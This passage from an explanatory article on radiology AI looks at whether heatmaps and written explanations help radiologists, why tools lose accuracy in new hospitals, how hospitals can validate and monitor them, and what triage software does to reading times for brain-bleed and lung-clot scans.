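The study is less informative about what makes the AI accurate. AuntMinnie credits the radiologists' descriptions for the rise from 27% to 76%, but the two set-ups also used different models. The better set-up also needed a radiologist to find and describe the abnormality first. The test was also unlike a normal day's work. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* notes that the cases came from a Korean teaching collection and that readers chose from a list of possible diagnoses.

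A randomized experiment from earlier in 2026 seems more favourable to written explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases to diagnose. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis as a bare answer, as a list of five possibilities with a short justification for each, or with a step-by-step explanation. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step explanation were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the bare answer.

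Part of this advantage came from better diagnoses, because asking GPT-4 for its reasoning also changed its answers. It was right in 80% of cases when it explained step by step and 75% when it gave a bare answer. When it gave a list of diagnoses, the first was right in 65% of cases. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three versions were equally right or equally wrong, the step-by-step explanation had no significant effect, but they note that this comparison leaves out the cases where the AI made the most difference. The step-by-step group still did better in another analysis that adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct.

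Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians notice the AI's errors, but their figures offer little support for this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the AI in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the bare answer. When the AI gave a list of five, radiologists followed a wrong first choice 80% of the time. The experiment is therefore a good reason for hospitals to avoid such lists with a model that often errs, but a weaker reason to expect step-by-step reasoning to expose mistakes.

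Spitzer and colleagues also cite evidence that written explanations can misrepresent how a model reached its answer. Some newer chest X-ray models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in tests of one, the reasoning affected the answer. But a radiologist reading a patient's scan will find it more useful to check whether the ring-shaped sign is there and whether another disease could cause it.

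### Explanation or validation?

Medical AI researchers Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that doctors should not rely on explanations to justify trusting an individual AI result. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls their position the Validation View. On this view, a clinician is justified in using an AI's output if researchers have tested the AI as rigorously as a drug or medical device, on many different populations. Doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work.

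Their main objection to heatmaps is what Holm calls the interpretability gap. A heatmap shows that an area mattered but not what about it mattered, so the doctor has to infer the rest. People tend to confirm what they already believe, so a radiologist who sees colour over a shadow will probably assume that the AI noticed the same shadow for the same reason. They also object that explanations produced after the fact may have no connection to how the network reached its result. Such explanations leave doctors with a false impression that they understand the network's reasoning.

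Holm defends the opposing Explanation View. Scientists learn from simplified models such as the ideal gas law, which real gases do not obey exactly, so a simplified account of a network could also be a genuine explanation. Text alongside a heatmap could narrow the interpretability gap. Holm's strongest argument concerns decisions that doctors and patients make together. If an AI recommends removing both of a patient's breasts, she will want to know why this is better than the alternatives, and a doctor who can only cite the AI's accuracy cannot help her decide.

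*Critical Engagement*, the philosophical paper discussed earlier, adds that doctors can learn from an AI's reasons. In one of its examples, a doctor discovers that an AI chose a different treatment partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She investigates, learns of a genetic risk she had overlooked and changes her mind. The paper also describes an AI that gave weight to creatinine, a substance in the blood, when predicting outcomes after cardiac arrest. This led researchers to develop a new score for choosing patients for treatment.

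The two sides disagree mainly about whether better explanations are achievable and whether medicine should wait for them. They are closer on today's heatmaps than they may seem. *Critical Engagement* counts an AI as transparent only if the explanation closely matches how the model works, and many heatmaps would not meet that condition. The paper accepts that the most accurate models may be unable to meet it.

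For imaging, the experiments support Ghassemi and colleagues' warning about false assurance. Their alternative, validation, is incomplete because it can show that half of a tool's flags are correct, but not whether the flag on a particular patient is one of them. Holm's argument about shared decisions applies better to recommending treatment than to finding disease. A radiologist who sees an irregular mass where the AI pointed can explain the diagnosis to the patient from the image, without knowing why the network marked it.

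When a radiologist sees nothing where the AI has flagged a possible cancer, no current heatmap can show whether the flag is a false alarm or the cancer is too subtle to see. Validation is essential in these cases because the best available guide is the tool's positive predictive value in similar patients.

### What to do with a highlighted area

A heatmap is most useful for showing radiologists roughly where to look, much like the circles that Urbanside's lung radiologists examined. The brightness of the colour doesn't help them judge what they find there.

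Heatmaps often miss small lesions, so an area without colour is not necessarily healthy. If the highlighted tissue looks normal, the radiologist should also check the area around it before dismissing the result. Colour over a metal marker or outside the body is a good reason to distrust the AI's score, but the patient may still have the disease.

Heatmaps help radiologists check only findings that have a location. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), radiologists used AI to stage cancer, which means combining tumour size with spread to lymph nodes and other organs. One type of explanation let them verify individual lesions, but not how the AI had combined them into a stage. They trusted another type more because it followed clinical reasoning, though it took more mental effort to use.

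## Does a tool perform as well in a new hospital as in its published tests?

A tool usually performs at least slightly worse in a new hospital. In a 2022 review of 86 radiology algorithms, about four in five scored lower on images from elsewhere, and about a quarter scored much lower. A hospital can rarely predict from published results which group its tool will fall into, so it has to test the tool on its own patients. Even a tool that performs as well as it did in its published tests will raise more false alarms for each correct one if the disease is rarer in the new hospital.

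External validation means testing a tool on images from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. Local validation means testing it on patients at the hospital that wants to use it.

### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

A neural network learns any pattern that correlates with the label in its training images, including patterns that come from the hospital. Scanners from different manufacturers produce images with different contrast and sharpness, and hospitals process and compress the files differently. If sicker patients tend to go to one hospital or scanner, the network can raise its score by recognising where an image came from. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The shortcut fails when the tool moves to a hospital where the pattern no longer correlates with the disease.

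The classic demonstration that a tool's performance can vary between hospitals is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The researchers used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained models on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and measured each model's AUC on X-rays it had not seen.

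| Training images | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both pooled | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained at a single hospital did worse at the other one. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but the Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to reveal a moderate drop in performance.

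The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on their pooled images and 0.815 in Indiana. It scored below 0.815 at each training hospital separately, so the drop doesn't show that it performed worse in a new place. The pooled figure is misleading because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled as showing pneumonia, against 1.2% of NIH's. The pooled AUC compares X-rays with and without pneumonia in pairs, and in nearly three-quarters of those pairs, the pneumonia case came from Mount Sinai and the other X-ray from NIH. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai one above every NIH one, gave an AUC of 0.861.

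Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital an image came from, and it did so correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It relied partly on the metal tokens that staff place beside the patient to mark left or right. Cropping out the tokens would not have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with near certainty.

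They also varied how much recognizing the hospital would help the network predict pneumonia, by changing the gap between the two hospitals' pneumonia rates. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with pneumonia in 5% of the patients overall. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. A developer who saw only the pooled results would have preferred the second network. That network was clearly no better in Indiana, though there were too few cases there to be sure how much worse it was.

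Zech and colleagues attribute Mount Sinai's high pneumonia rate to its patients and its labels. Most of its X-rays came from portable machines, which staff take to inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department, whereas Indiana's patients were all outpatients. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's reports also counted pneumonia as present whenever the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

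A hospital that trains a tool on its own images can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays taken in the emergency department from those taken on the wards without error. The two areas used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked back at the images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so the type of machine was a clue to the disease.

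Some shortcuts work in every hospital, so external validation can miss them. Doctors treat a pneumothorax by putting a tube into the chest, and many of the NIH X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show the tube. A network that learned to detect tubes might score well in any hospital and still miss a pneumothorax in a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department and has no tube yet.

### How much accuracy tools lose

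*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) compared internal and external results for 86 algorithms from 83 studies. According to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, 70 had a lower AUC on the external images. AUC fell by at least 0.10 for 21 algorithms and by between 0.05 and 0.10 for another 21. It changed by less than 0.05 for 40 and rose by 0.05 or more for four.

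Yu and colleagues advise caution when an algorithm performs better on external data, because some training images may have leaked into the external set or the set may be unrepresentative. Pearson reports in *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* that, in one case, the external images came from a public breast ultrasound collection of very straightforward examples. Published studies may also understate how much performance falls, since researchers have less reason to publish an algorithm that failed elsewhere. Only three of the 83 studies collected any of their data prospectively.

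A newer review found smaller losses, but it is a weak source. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) covered six studies of CT and MRI tools and reported a median fall in AUC of about 0.03. One of its examples is wrong. It reports that a prostate tool's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.91, but in the original study, *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, 0.95 was the radiologists' score and 0.91 was the AI's, on the same 252 patients from six sites. Without that example, three AUC comparisons remain, with falls of between 0.01 and 0.04.

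The individual studies are more useful than the median. A tool that tells COVID-19 from influenza and normal lungs on chest CT had an AUC of 0.91 internally and 0.90 externally. Another, which classifies cancer that has spread to the bones, fell from 92.3% accuracy to 91.1%. But a neck fracture detector's specificity fell from 94% to 70% in a group of older trauma patients, while its sensitivity barely changed, from 85% to 86%. The external test had only 100 patients, half of them with fractures, but a fall that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Older necks have more worn and irregular bone, which a network trained on few older patients may misclassify as a fracture.

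### One prostate tool in many hospitals

The prostate MRI study published in October 2026 is a much larger test. Researchers led from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands trained a network called PI-CAI-2B on more than 18,000 MRI examinations. Saha, Bosma and colleagues (2025) had already set out the plan in *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening*. The training scans would come from 26 cities in 14 countries, and the external scans from three clinical trials in 20 other cities.

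The prostate MRI tool performed well on average. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 for men with suspected cancer in the international PRIME trial, 0.89 in a Stockholm screening trial and 0.84 in a London one. But the tool's accuracy varied widely between hospitals. *AI spoort prostaatkanker op met wisselend resultaat* (van den Elsen, 2026) reports that accuracy was excellent in 32% of hospitals, about average in 40% and lower in 28%. Some of this variation may be due to chance, because PRIME's 476 patients came from 18 cities, an average of about 26 per city.

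The same threshold also produced different results in Stockholm and London. In Stockholm, the AI found about 26% more high-grade cancers than the radiologists had, but more than doubled the number of unnecessary biopsies. In London, it found about as many significant cancers as the radiologists and cut unnecessary biopsies by more than 19%.

The AI agreed with the final diagnosis in 83% of the PRIME cases, against 67.4% for radiologists, but two features of the study weaken this comparison. Under the study's plan, the radiologists' figure is an estimate based on 62 radiologists who had read 400 other scans in an earlier study. Many men also had no biopsy or follow-up to confirm the diagnosis (about 33% in PRIME, 59% in London and 67% in Stockholm). For them, the final diagnosis was the agreed opinion of at least two specialist radiologists. The researchers therefore measured agreement, and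 they conclude that the AI is comparable to radiologists rather than better.

Accuracy can vary as much between groups of patients as between hospitals. *Can an Emerging AI Software for Prostate MRI Offer Consistent Performance* (Hall, 2026) describes a test of a commercial Siemens tool on 600 men, presented at the December 2026 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. The tool's AUC was 0.832 for men who had never had a biopsy and 0.822 for men with an earlier negative biopsy, but only 0.707 for the 123 men under active surveillance (monitoring a known cancer instead of treating it). This is probably because these men already have a tumour, and distinguishing a dangerous tumour from a harmless one is harder. The PI-CAI-2B study excluded men with earlier cancer findings from its external tests, so its results don't measure accuracy for this group.

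### The same tool, fewer correct alarms

The tool described earlier has 90% sensitivity and specificity, and half its alarms were correct at a hospital where 10% of scans showed the disease. If it moved to a hospital where 2% of scans show the disease, and its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, it would flag 18 of the 20 diseased scans in every 1,000, but also 98 of the 980 healthy ones. Only 18 of its 116 alarms, about 16%, would be correct.

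The general formula, with prevalence meaning the share of scans that show the disease, is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

A flag from this tool multiplies the odds of disease by 0.90/0.10, or nine. At the first hospital, a flag raises the odds from 1 to 9 to even. At the second, it raises them from 1 to 49 to 9 to 49. For half its flags to be correct there, the tool would need a specificity of about 98%.

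In the pneumonia study, with the threshold set at each site to catch at least 95% of cases, 49% of the alarms from the network trained on both hospitals were correct at Mount Sinai, compared with 1.3% in Indiana. Nearly all of the difference came from the rarity of pneumonia among outpatients. The network's specificity was also lower in Indiana, but if it had been the same as at Mount Sinai, the share of correct alarms would still have been only 1.8%. The same problem affects brain-bleed alerts in any hospital where few head scans show a bleed.

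Radiologists who move between such hospitals would be right to treat the same mark differently. The American College of Radiology (ACR) has an online catalogue of FDA-cleared tools, which now includes a calculator that predicts a product's errors from the prevalence of disease among a practice's patients. Practices can use it for a quick check before buying, but a tool's specificity can also differ between hospitals. If the 90% specificity fell to 70% among the second hospital's patients, there would be 294 false alarms instead of 98, and about 6% of alarms would be correct.

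### Testing a tool on the hospital's own patients

A hospital first has to decide which scans to test the tool on. The simplest fair sample is every eligible scan over some period, including the blurred ones and those from the oldest scanner. If staff pick only clear examples, the tool will seem more accurate than it is.

The ground truth should be as strong as the one used for the published score. Otherwise the hospital cannot tell whether a poor result comes from the tool or the test, which was the problem with the breast pilots at Urbanside. For cancer, this means pathology and at least a year of follow-up, so the scans have to be at least a year old.

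The sample size a hospital needs depends mainly on how many diseased scans it must include. A measured sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points with 100 diseased scans and about 13 points with 20. If 2% of scans are diseased, it takes 5,000 consecutive scans to find 100. The hospital can save work by taking 100 known cases from its pathology records, adding 200 randomly chosen healthy scans, and correcting for prevalence with the formula above. This introduces verification bias, because the known cases are mostly ones its radiologists caught.

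Subgroup checks need even more scans. The hospital should choose a few groups beforehand, such as inpatients, older patients and each make of scanner, because anyone who checks thirty groups will find one that looks bad by chance. The prostate result for men under surveillance is the kind of difference worth looking for, since it was not visible in the overall AUC of 0.813.

If the product allows it, the hospital can then adjust the threshold. It should choose the threshold on one set of scans and test it on another, because a threshold usually performs better on the scans used to choose it.

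The next step is a silent trial, in which the tool analyses new scans as they arrive but radiologists do not see the results. This can reveal problems that a collection of old scans may not, such as the wrong images reaching the software or one department's files arriving inverted. The radiologists' reports also remain independent of the AI, but the trial cannot show how radiologists will respond to its results.

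A silent trial on 1,000 scans can require little review. In the example with 2% prevalence, the hospital reviews 116 flagged scans and learns the tool's positive predictive value to within about seven percentage points. Missed disease is much harder to measure. The 884 unflagged scans would include only two with disease, and a random check of 100 of them would have about a one in five chance of including at least one of the two.

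The hospital keeps monitoring the tool after it goes live because scanners, patients and software all change, which is known as drift. The number of flags is the easiest thing to track. If the hospital runs 1,000 scans a month, it should expect between about 96 and 136 flags in most months. A fall in specificity from 90% to 80% would roughly double the false alarms, which would be obvious. But a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 60% would remove only six flags a month, too few to notice amid the usual monthly variation, so the hospital also has to compare the tool's results with later biopsies and diagnoses. In Hall's report on their study, Saha and colleagues warn that shifts in the mix of cases may not be immediately apparent.

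### When the vendor changes the model

A local test applies only to the version tested. In the United States, a company normally needs a new FDA clearance before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has also allowed a company to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can later make those changes without a new application. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

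The plans let companies correct a weakness sooner, for example by retraining a tool on images from a new scanner. They also mean a tool can change after a hospital has validated it. An update that improves a tool's average performance across many hospitals may still make it worse in one of them. Hospitals should therefore require notice of every update and keep a fixed set of local scans to compare the old and new versions. They should not give those scans to the vendor, who might train on them.

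### Guidance, a registry and accreditation

The American College of Radiology (ACR, 2026) announced that its council had approved a practice parameter, or professional guideline, for imaging AI, which it wrote with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). SIIM describes responsible use under the guideline as "an ongoing process rather than a single event". It covers choosing tools, testing them before use, monitoring them and protecting patient privacy, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR, SIIM approve AI practice parameter, launch Assess-AI registry*. Facilities that follow the guideline can earn the ARCH-AI designation, which the college has offered since 2024.

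The guideline is not law, but it could matter in court. The ACR text quotes an Arizona judge's opinion that published professional standards are useful in determining what care a doctor owed.

The college also runs a national registry, Assess-AI, to help practices monitor their tools after deployment. On December 1, 2026, it launched an accreditation programme for radiology facilities that use AI, which *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes as the world's first. The programme will assess how facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027, according to *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* (Jeffries, 2026). Such accreditation can show that a hospital checks its tools, which is different from showing that the tools are accurate there.

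### Can a small hospital afford to check?

External validation is the better guide to whether a tool is worth considering, and a hospital gets it free. It is most informative when it covers many sites and reports them separately. For some tools, it may not exist. Shea, Wesolowski and colleagues (2026) write in *Real-world assessment of a deep learning neural network algorithm* that none of more than 30 studies of prostate MRI algorithms had used truly external images, although the 2025 test at six sites seems to be an exception. Even from the best external study, a hospital cannot learn whether it will be among the 28% where the tool does less well, or whether the tool will still work after the scanner is replaced. It can learn both through repeated local validation, so it should not accept a vendor's external results instead.

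Full local validation is probably beyond most small hospitals. A hospital that performs 1,000 relevant scans a year, with disease in 2% of them, would need five years to collect 100 scans that show disease, and the vendor would have changed the tool by then. The ACR calls its own registry a cost-effective way to monitor AI, but a small hospital would still need staff to send in data and act on the results.

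Pooling cases with similar hospitals would provide enough scans to measure sensitivity, but it could hide a local failure. If a tool's sensitivity were 90% in four hospitals and 50% in a fifth of the same size, the pooled figure would be 82%, which might look acceptable. The fifth hospital would have only 20 diseased scans in a year, too few to measure sensitivity precisely. It could still detect a failure this large, because the tool would find about 10 of them instead of 18. A small hospital can also review every flag during a silent trial, at about ten a month. A hospital without the staff for that will struggle to use the tool safely.

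## What happens when AI flags urgent scans for brain bleeding and lung clots?

Triage software changes the order in which radiologists read scans, so some patients wait less because others wait longer. In the hospitals that have measured the effect, it cut waits by hours for some routine scans but by little or nothing for emergency scans, which radiologists usually read first anyway. In the longest record of its use, from eight US sites, radiologists agreed with a lung-clot tool more often over time, but the record doesn't show whether their diagnoses improved.

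### A queue of 20 head scans

Suppose a radiologist has a queue of 20 head CTs and spends three minutes on each. The 15th scan shows an intracranial hemorrhage, or bleeding inside the skull, and would wait 42 minutes to be read. A triage tool flags this scan, along with two normal ones in 8th and 11th place, and moves all three to the front in their original order. The scan with the bleed now waits six minutes, behind the two false alarms.

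The scan in 5th place also shows a bleed, but the tool misses it. The three flagged scans move ahead of this one, so it waits 21 minutes instead of 12.

| Scan | Wait without AI | Wait with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bleed in 15th place, flagged | 42 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Bleed in 5th place, missed | 12 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Healthy scan in 8th place, flagged | 21 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Healthy scan in 20th place, not flagged | 57 minutes | 57 minutes |

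The average wait for the 20 scans is 28.5 minutes with or without the tool. The tool is useful here because it cuts the combined wait for the two scans with bleeds from 54 minutes to 27, even though one of them waits longer than before.

The scans that move back can also include emergencies the tool wasn't designed to find. FDA researchers simulated a queue with one radiologist and two AI tools (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025, *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*). One tool looked for blocked arteries in the brain and the other for subdural bleeds, which lie between the brain and the skull. Patients with either condition waited less. Patients with subarachnoid bleeds, which spread over the surface of the brain, waited much longer because neither tool looked for them.

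A more sensitive threshold does not always help the patients the tool is meant to find. In a simpler version of the model, patients with blocked arteries saved the most time when the tool wrongly flagged about a fifth of the scans without a blockage. Beyond that point, false alarms crowded the front of the queue, and the average delay for patients with subdural bleeds grew from under 15 minutes to about 50. Mastrianni and colleagues had no hospital data to check these modelled results against. Baruah and Rathore simulated a single bleed-detection tool in *Translating Classifier Scores into Clinical Impact* and found only minimal delays for other patients.

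### When triage saves no time

If a radiologist is free when a scan arrives, there is no queue to jump. An earlier FDA model, *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023), expresses this as traffic intensity, the rate at which scans arrive divided by the rate at which radiologists can read them. With *n* radiologists on duty, it is roughly:

traffic intensity = average reading time / (*n* × average time between arrivals)

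Near 0, radiologists are mostly idle and scans hardly wait. Near 1, they are almost always busy and the queue grows long.

In *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025) studied an academic medical center that introduced an AI triage tool for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. They measured the time from the end of the scan to the first report for patients who had a clot.

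| | Working hours | Nights, weekends and holidays |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between arrivals, all scans | 2.17 minutes | 3.19 minutes |
| Traffic intensity with three radiologists | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Mean time to report before AI | 68.9 minutes | 44.8 minutes |
| Mean time to report with AI | 46.7 minutes | 42.0 minutes |

The 22-minute saving in working hours was statistically significant, but the saving of about three minutes at other times was not. Much of the improvement came from shortening the longest waits. In working hours, the slowest 2.5% of reports on patients with clots took more than 425 minutes before the tool arrived and more than 199 afterwards, while the median fell from 35 to 22 minutes.

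The FDA's model predicted savings of 29.6 and 2.1 minutes, close to the actual savings. This match is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because the prediction assumed three radiologists and the department said it usually had three or four. With four, the model predicts almost no saving, even in working hours. A fourth radiologist would shorten the wait for everyone, including patients whose clots the tool misses.

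Thompson and colleagues also had to discard nearly a third of the scans because the recorded times put the report before the end of the scan. Staff had entered the scan times by hand.

AI triage may not save time even when the queue is long. The urgent scan may already be at the front because the emergency department ordered it. The software may send an alert without moving the scan up the queue, or its result may arrive after the radiologist has opened the scan.

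### Brain-bleed tools in use

The largest reduction in waiting time comes from an early trial described in *Advanced machine learning in action*. For 11 weeks in 2017, an algorithm checked 347 routine head CTs and upgraded 94 of them to urgent. Radiologists interpreted the upgraded scans after a median of 19 minutes, compared with 512 minutes for routine scans. They did not know that the software had upgraded any scans, according to *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging*.

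Sixty of the 94 upgraded scans showed a bleed, and five of these were new bleeds in outpatients. But the algorithm's sensitivity was only 70%, so about 26 other scans with bleeds stayed in the slow queue.

*Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, a study of the Israeli company Aidoc's software, also found that radiologists opened flagged outpatient and inpatient scans significantly sooner, but not flagged emergency scans. The systematic review gives average times of 70 minutes instead of 674 for outpatients, and 352 instead of 390 for inpatients.

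How the software delivers its flag also matters. Bhalla and O'Connor (2021), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Tell Radiologists Which Study to Read Next?*, comment on a study by O'Neill and colleagues that tried three methods in a busy neuroradiology department between 2017 and 2019:

1. A pop-up on a side monitor had no effect on waiting or reporting times.
2. A mark beside the scan in the worklist had no effect either.
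3. When the department used the flag to move scans up the list, flagged scans waited 12.0 minutes and unflagged ones 15.5 minutes, after adjusting for the length of the queue.

The saving was greatest for scans that doctors had ordered as routine. The third result compares flagged scans with unflagged ones, so part of the 3.4-minute gap could come from unflagged scans waiting longer.

The largest prospective test of a pop-up alert also had a null result. Savage and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage*, studied 9,954 head CTs at one center in 2021, first without AI and then with it.

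| | Without AI (3,716 scans) | With AI (6,238 scans) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' sensitivity | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| Radiologists' specificity | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Mean time to report a bleed | 147.1 minutes | 149.9 minutes |

Only the fall in specificity was statistically significant, and it amounts to about five more false diagnoses of a bleed per 1,000 patients without one. Radiologists missed so few bleeds on their own that the tool could hardly improve their accuracy. It could have saved time, since reports on bleeds took nearly two and a half hours on average, but O'Neill and colleagues' results suggest that a pop-up is a poor way to do so. Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* reports that radiologists alone were more accurate than the software alone.

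The true sensitivities may be somewhat lower. A panel reviewed every scan where the report and the AI disagreed, but only a sample of those where they agreed, so it could have overlooked bleeds that both had missed.

False alarms can also slow radiologists down. Del Gaizo and colleagues (2024) studied a US teleradiology service, whose radiologists read scans remotely for many hospitals. Only 2.7% of its head CTs showed a bleed and, as expected where bleeds are rare, only 21% of the tool's flags were correct. Radiologists took an average of 9 minutes 40 seconds to read a healthy scan that the tool had flagged, about a minute longer than one it had not flagged. The researchers concluded that these delays might outweigh the tool's benefits in such a service.

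In a newer study of 375 emergency patients, *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (July 2026), the software produced its result about 59 minutes sooner than the radiologist. The study did not compare reporting times before and after a hospital adopted the tool, so it does not show whether the tool made reporting faster. An earlier result helps a patient only if someone acts on it. The software was also less accurate on night shifts, when a hospital might most want its help.

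### What the tools miss and what they mistake for blood

*Revolutionizing Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* compared a tool from the company Viz.ai with neuroradiologists' reports on 4,203 head CTs. The tool found 85% of the bleeds, but its sensitivity depended on where the blood was:

| Location of the bleed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Inside the brain tissue | 94% |
| Between the brain and the skull (subdural) | 83% |
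| Over the surface of the brain (subarachnoid) | 79% |
| In the brain's fluid-filled chambers (intraventricular) | 44% |

The tool did better on large and recent bleeds, so the ones it missed were probably less urgent on average. This makes the misses somewhat less worrying in a triage tool, although a small bleed can still grow while the scan waits.

Voter and colleagues (2021) found that Aidoc's tool had a sensitivity of 92.3% and a specificity of 97.7% on 3,605 emergency head CTs. About one flag in five was wrong. The tool performed worse on patients with previous brain surgery.

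Fresh blood looks bright on a CT scan taken without contrast dye, but so do some harmless things, such as calcium deposits, which are common. Dense bone or metal can also cause bright streaks. A radiologist can often recognize these by their shape and position, or because an earlier scan shows the same spot.

### Do reports on lung clots arrive sooner?

Studies of lung-clot triage also disagree. Thompson and colleagues set their own results beside those of Schmuelling, Rothenberg, Batra, Topff and their respective colleagues.

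| Study | Time to report a clot | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Schmuelling (2021), emergency department | 7 minutes shorter on average | No |
| Rothenberg (2023) | Mean fell from 52.1 to 44.0 minutes | No |
| Batra (2023) | Mean fell from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes | Yes |
| Thompson (2025), working hours | Mean fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes | Yes |
| Topff (2023), incidental clots | Median fell from 7,772 to 148 minutes | Described as a drastic reduction |

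Incidental clots show up on scans ordered for another reason, such as checking a cancer. Nobody is looking for them urgently, so the scan may wait days to be read. In Topff and colleagues' study, the median wait fell from more than five days to about two and a half hours. But Savage's group found no significant change for incidental clots at its hospital.

A scan's place in the queue explains much of this pattern. In Batra and colleagues' study, the wait for routine-priority scans with clots fell from 43.7 to 15.3 minutes during regular hours, according to a summary on the website of Aidoc, which makes the tool. Schmuelling and colleagues found that nine months after an emergency department adopted AI, there was no significant improvement in how quickly reports reached doctors or patients moved through the department.

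### Five years of lung-clot alerts at eight sites

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues assembled the longest record of how radiologists respond to such a tool. They collected 117,063 scans for suspected lung clots, taken between 2012 and 2024 and signed by 389 radiologists at eight sites of one US health system. The sites adopted the tool at different times between August 2019 and July 2022.

When the tool flagged a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and displayed an orange alert with a preview of the most suspicious image, overlaid with a heatmap. Unflagged scans kept their place and showed a grey indicator.

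The radiologists agreed with 84% of the tool's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. The researchers infer that radiologists accept negative results more readily, but the rarity of clots can explain the difference. Of every 1,000 scans, the tool flagged about 107. Radiologists reported no clot on about 17 of those, and reported a clot on about 16 of the scans it didn't flag. These similar numbers of disagreements produce very different percentages because the tool flagged far fewer scans than it left unflagged.

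Agreement is also different from accuracy, because a tool that never flagged anything would have missed every clot and still agreed with these radiologists on about 90% of scans.

In a study of 32,501 scans at Northwell Health in New York, the AI tool and the radiologists agreed on 97.8% of scans, according to Iversen (2026) in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*. But the tool missed 15% of the confirmed clots, according to Respiratory Therapy. Other experts reviewed the disagreements and sided with the radiologist in 88.7% of them. In an earlier analysis, however, 3% of the clots were detected only by the AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Large study finds benefit for AI in acute pulmonary embolism*.

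Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues had no such review. Their closest check on who was right used patients who had a second scan within 30 days. When the radiologist had rejected the flag on the first scan, both the radiologist and the tool found a clot on 31% of the second scans, and neither found one on 65%. The percentages suggest that this group had only about 26 patients. A second scan also can't establish whether there was a clot on the first, because clots can form or dissolve in between.

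### Learning or automation bias?

The fall in rejections, from 30% of the tool's positive results in the first year to 12% by the second, could reflect either learning or automation bias. To see how the two would differ, suppose the tool flags 100 scans, 85 of which really show a clot.

| | Real clots rejected | False alarms rejected | Total rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 15 | 15 | 30 |
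| Second year, after learning | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Second year, with automation bias | 6 | 6 | 12 |

After learning, the radiologists report all 85 clots and accept only three false alarms. With automation bias, they still reject six real clots and now accept nine false alarms, so nine patients may receive blood thinners they don't need. The hospital's record of rejections would look the same in both cases.

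Throughout the study, radiologists reported a clot on 2–3% of the scans the tool left unflagged, which is slight evidence against automation bias. If they had been deferring to the tool in general, they should have reported fewer clots on those scans too. But a radiologist could defer to alerts and still search unflagged scans carefully. The fall could also have other causes, since the company improved the software's interface during these years and some radiologists left or joined.

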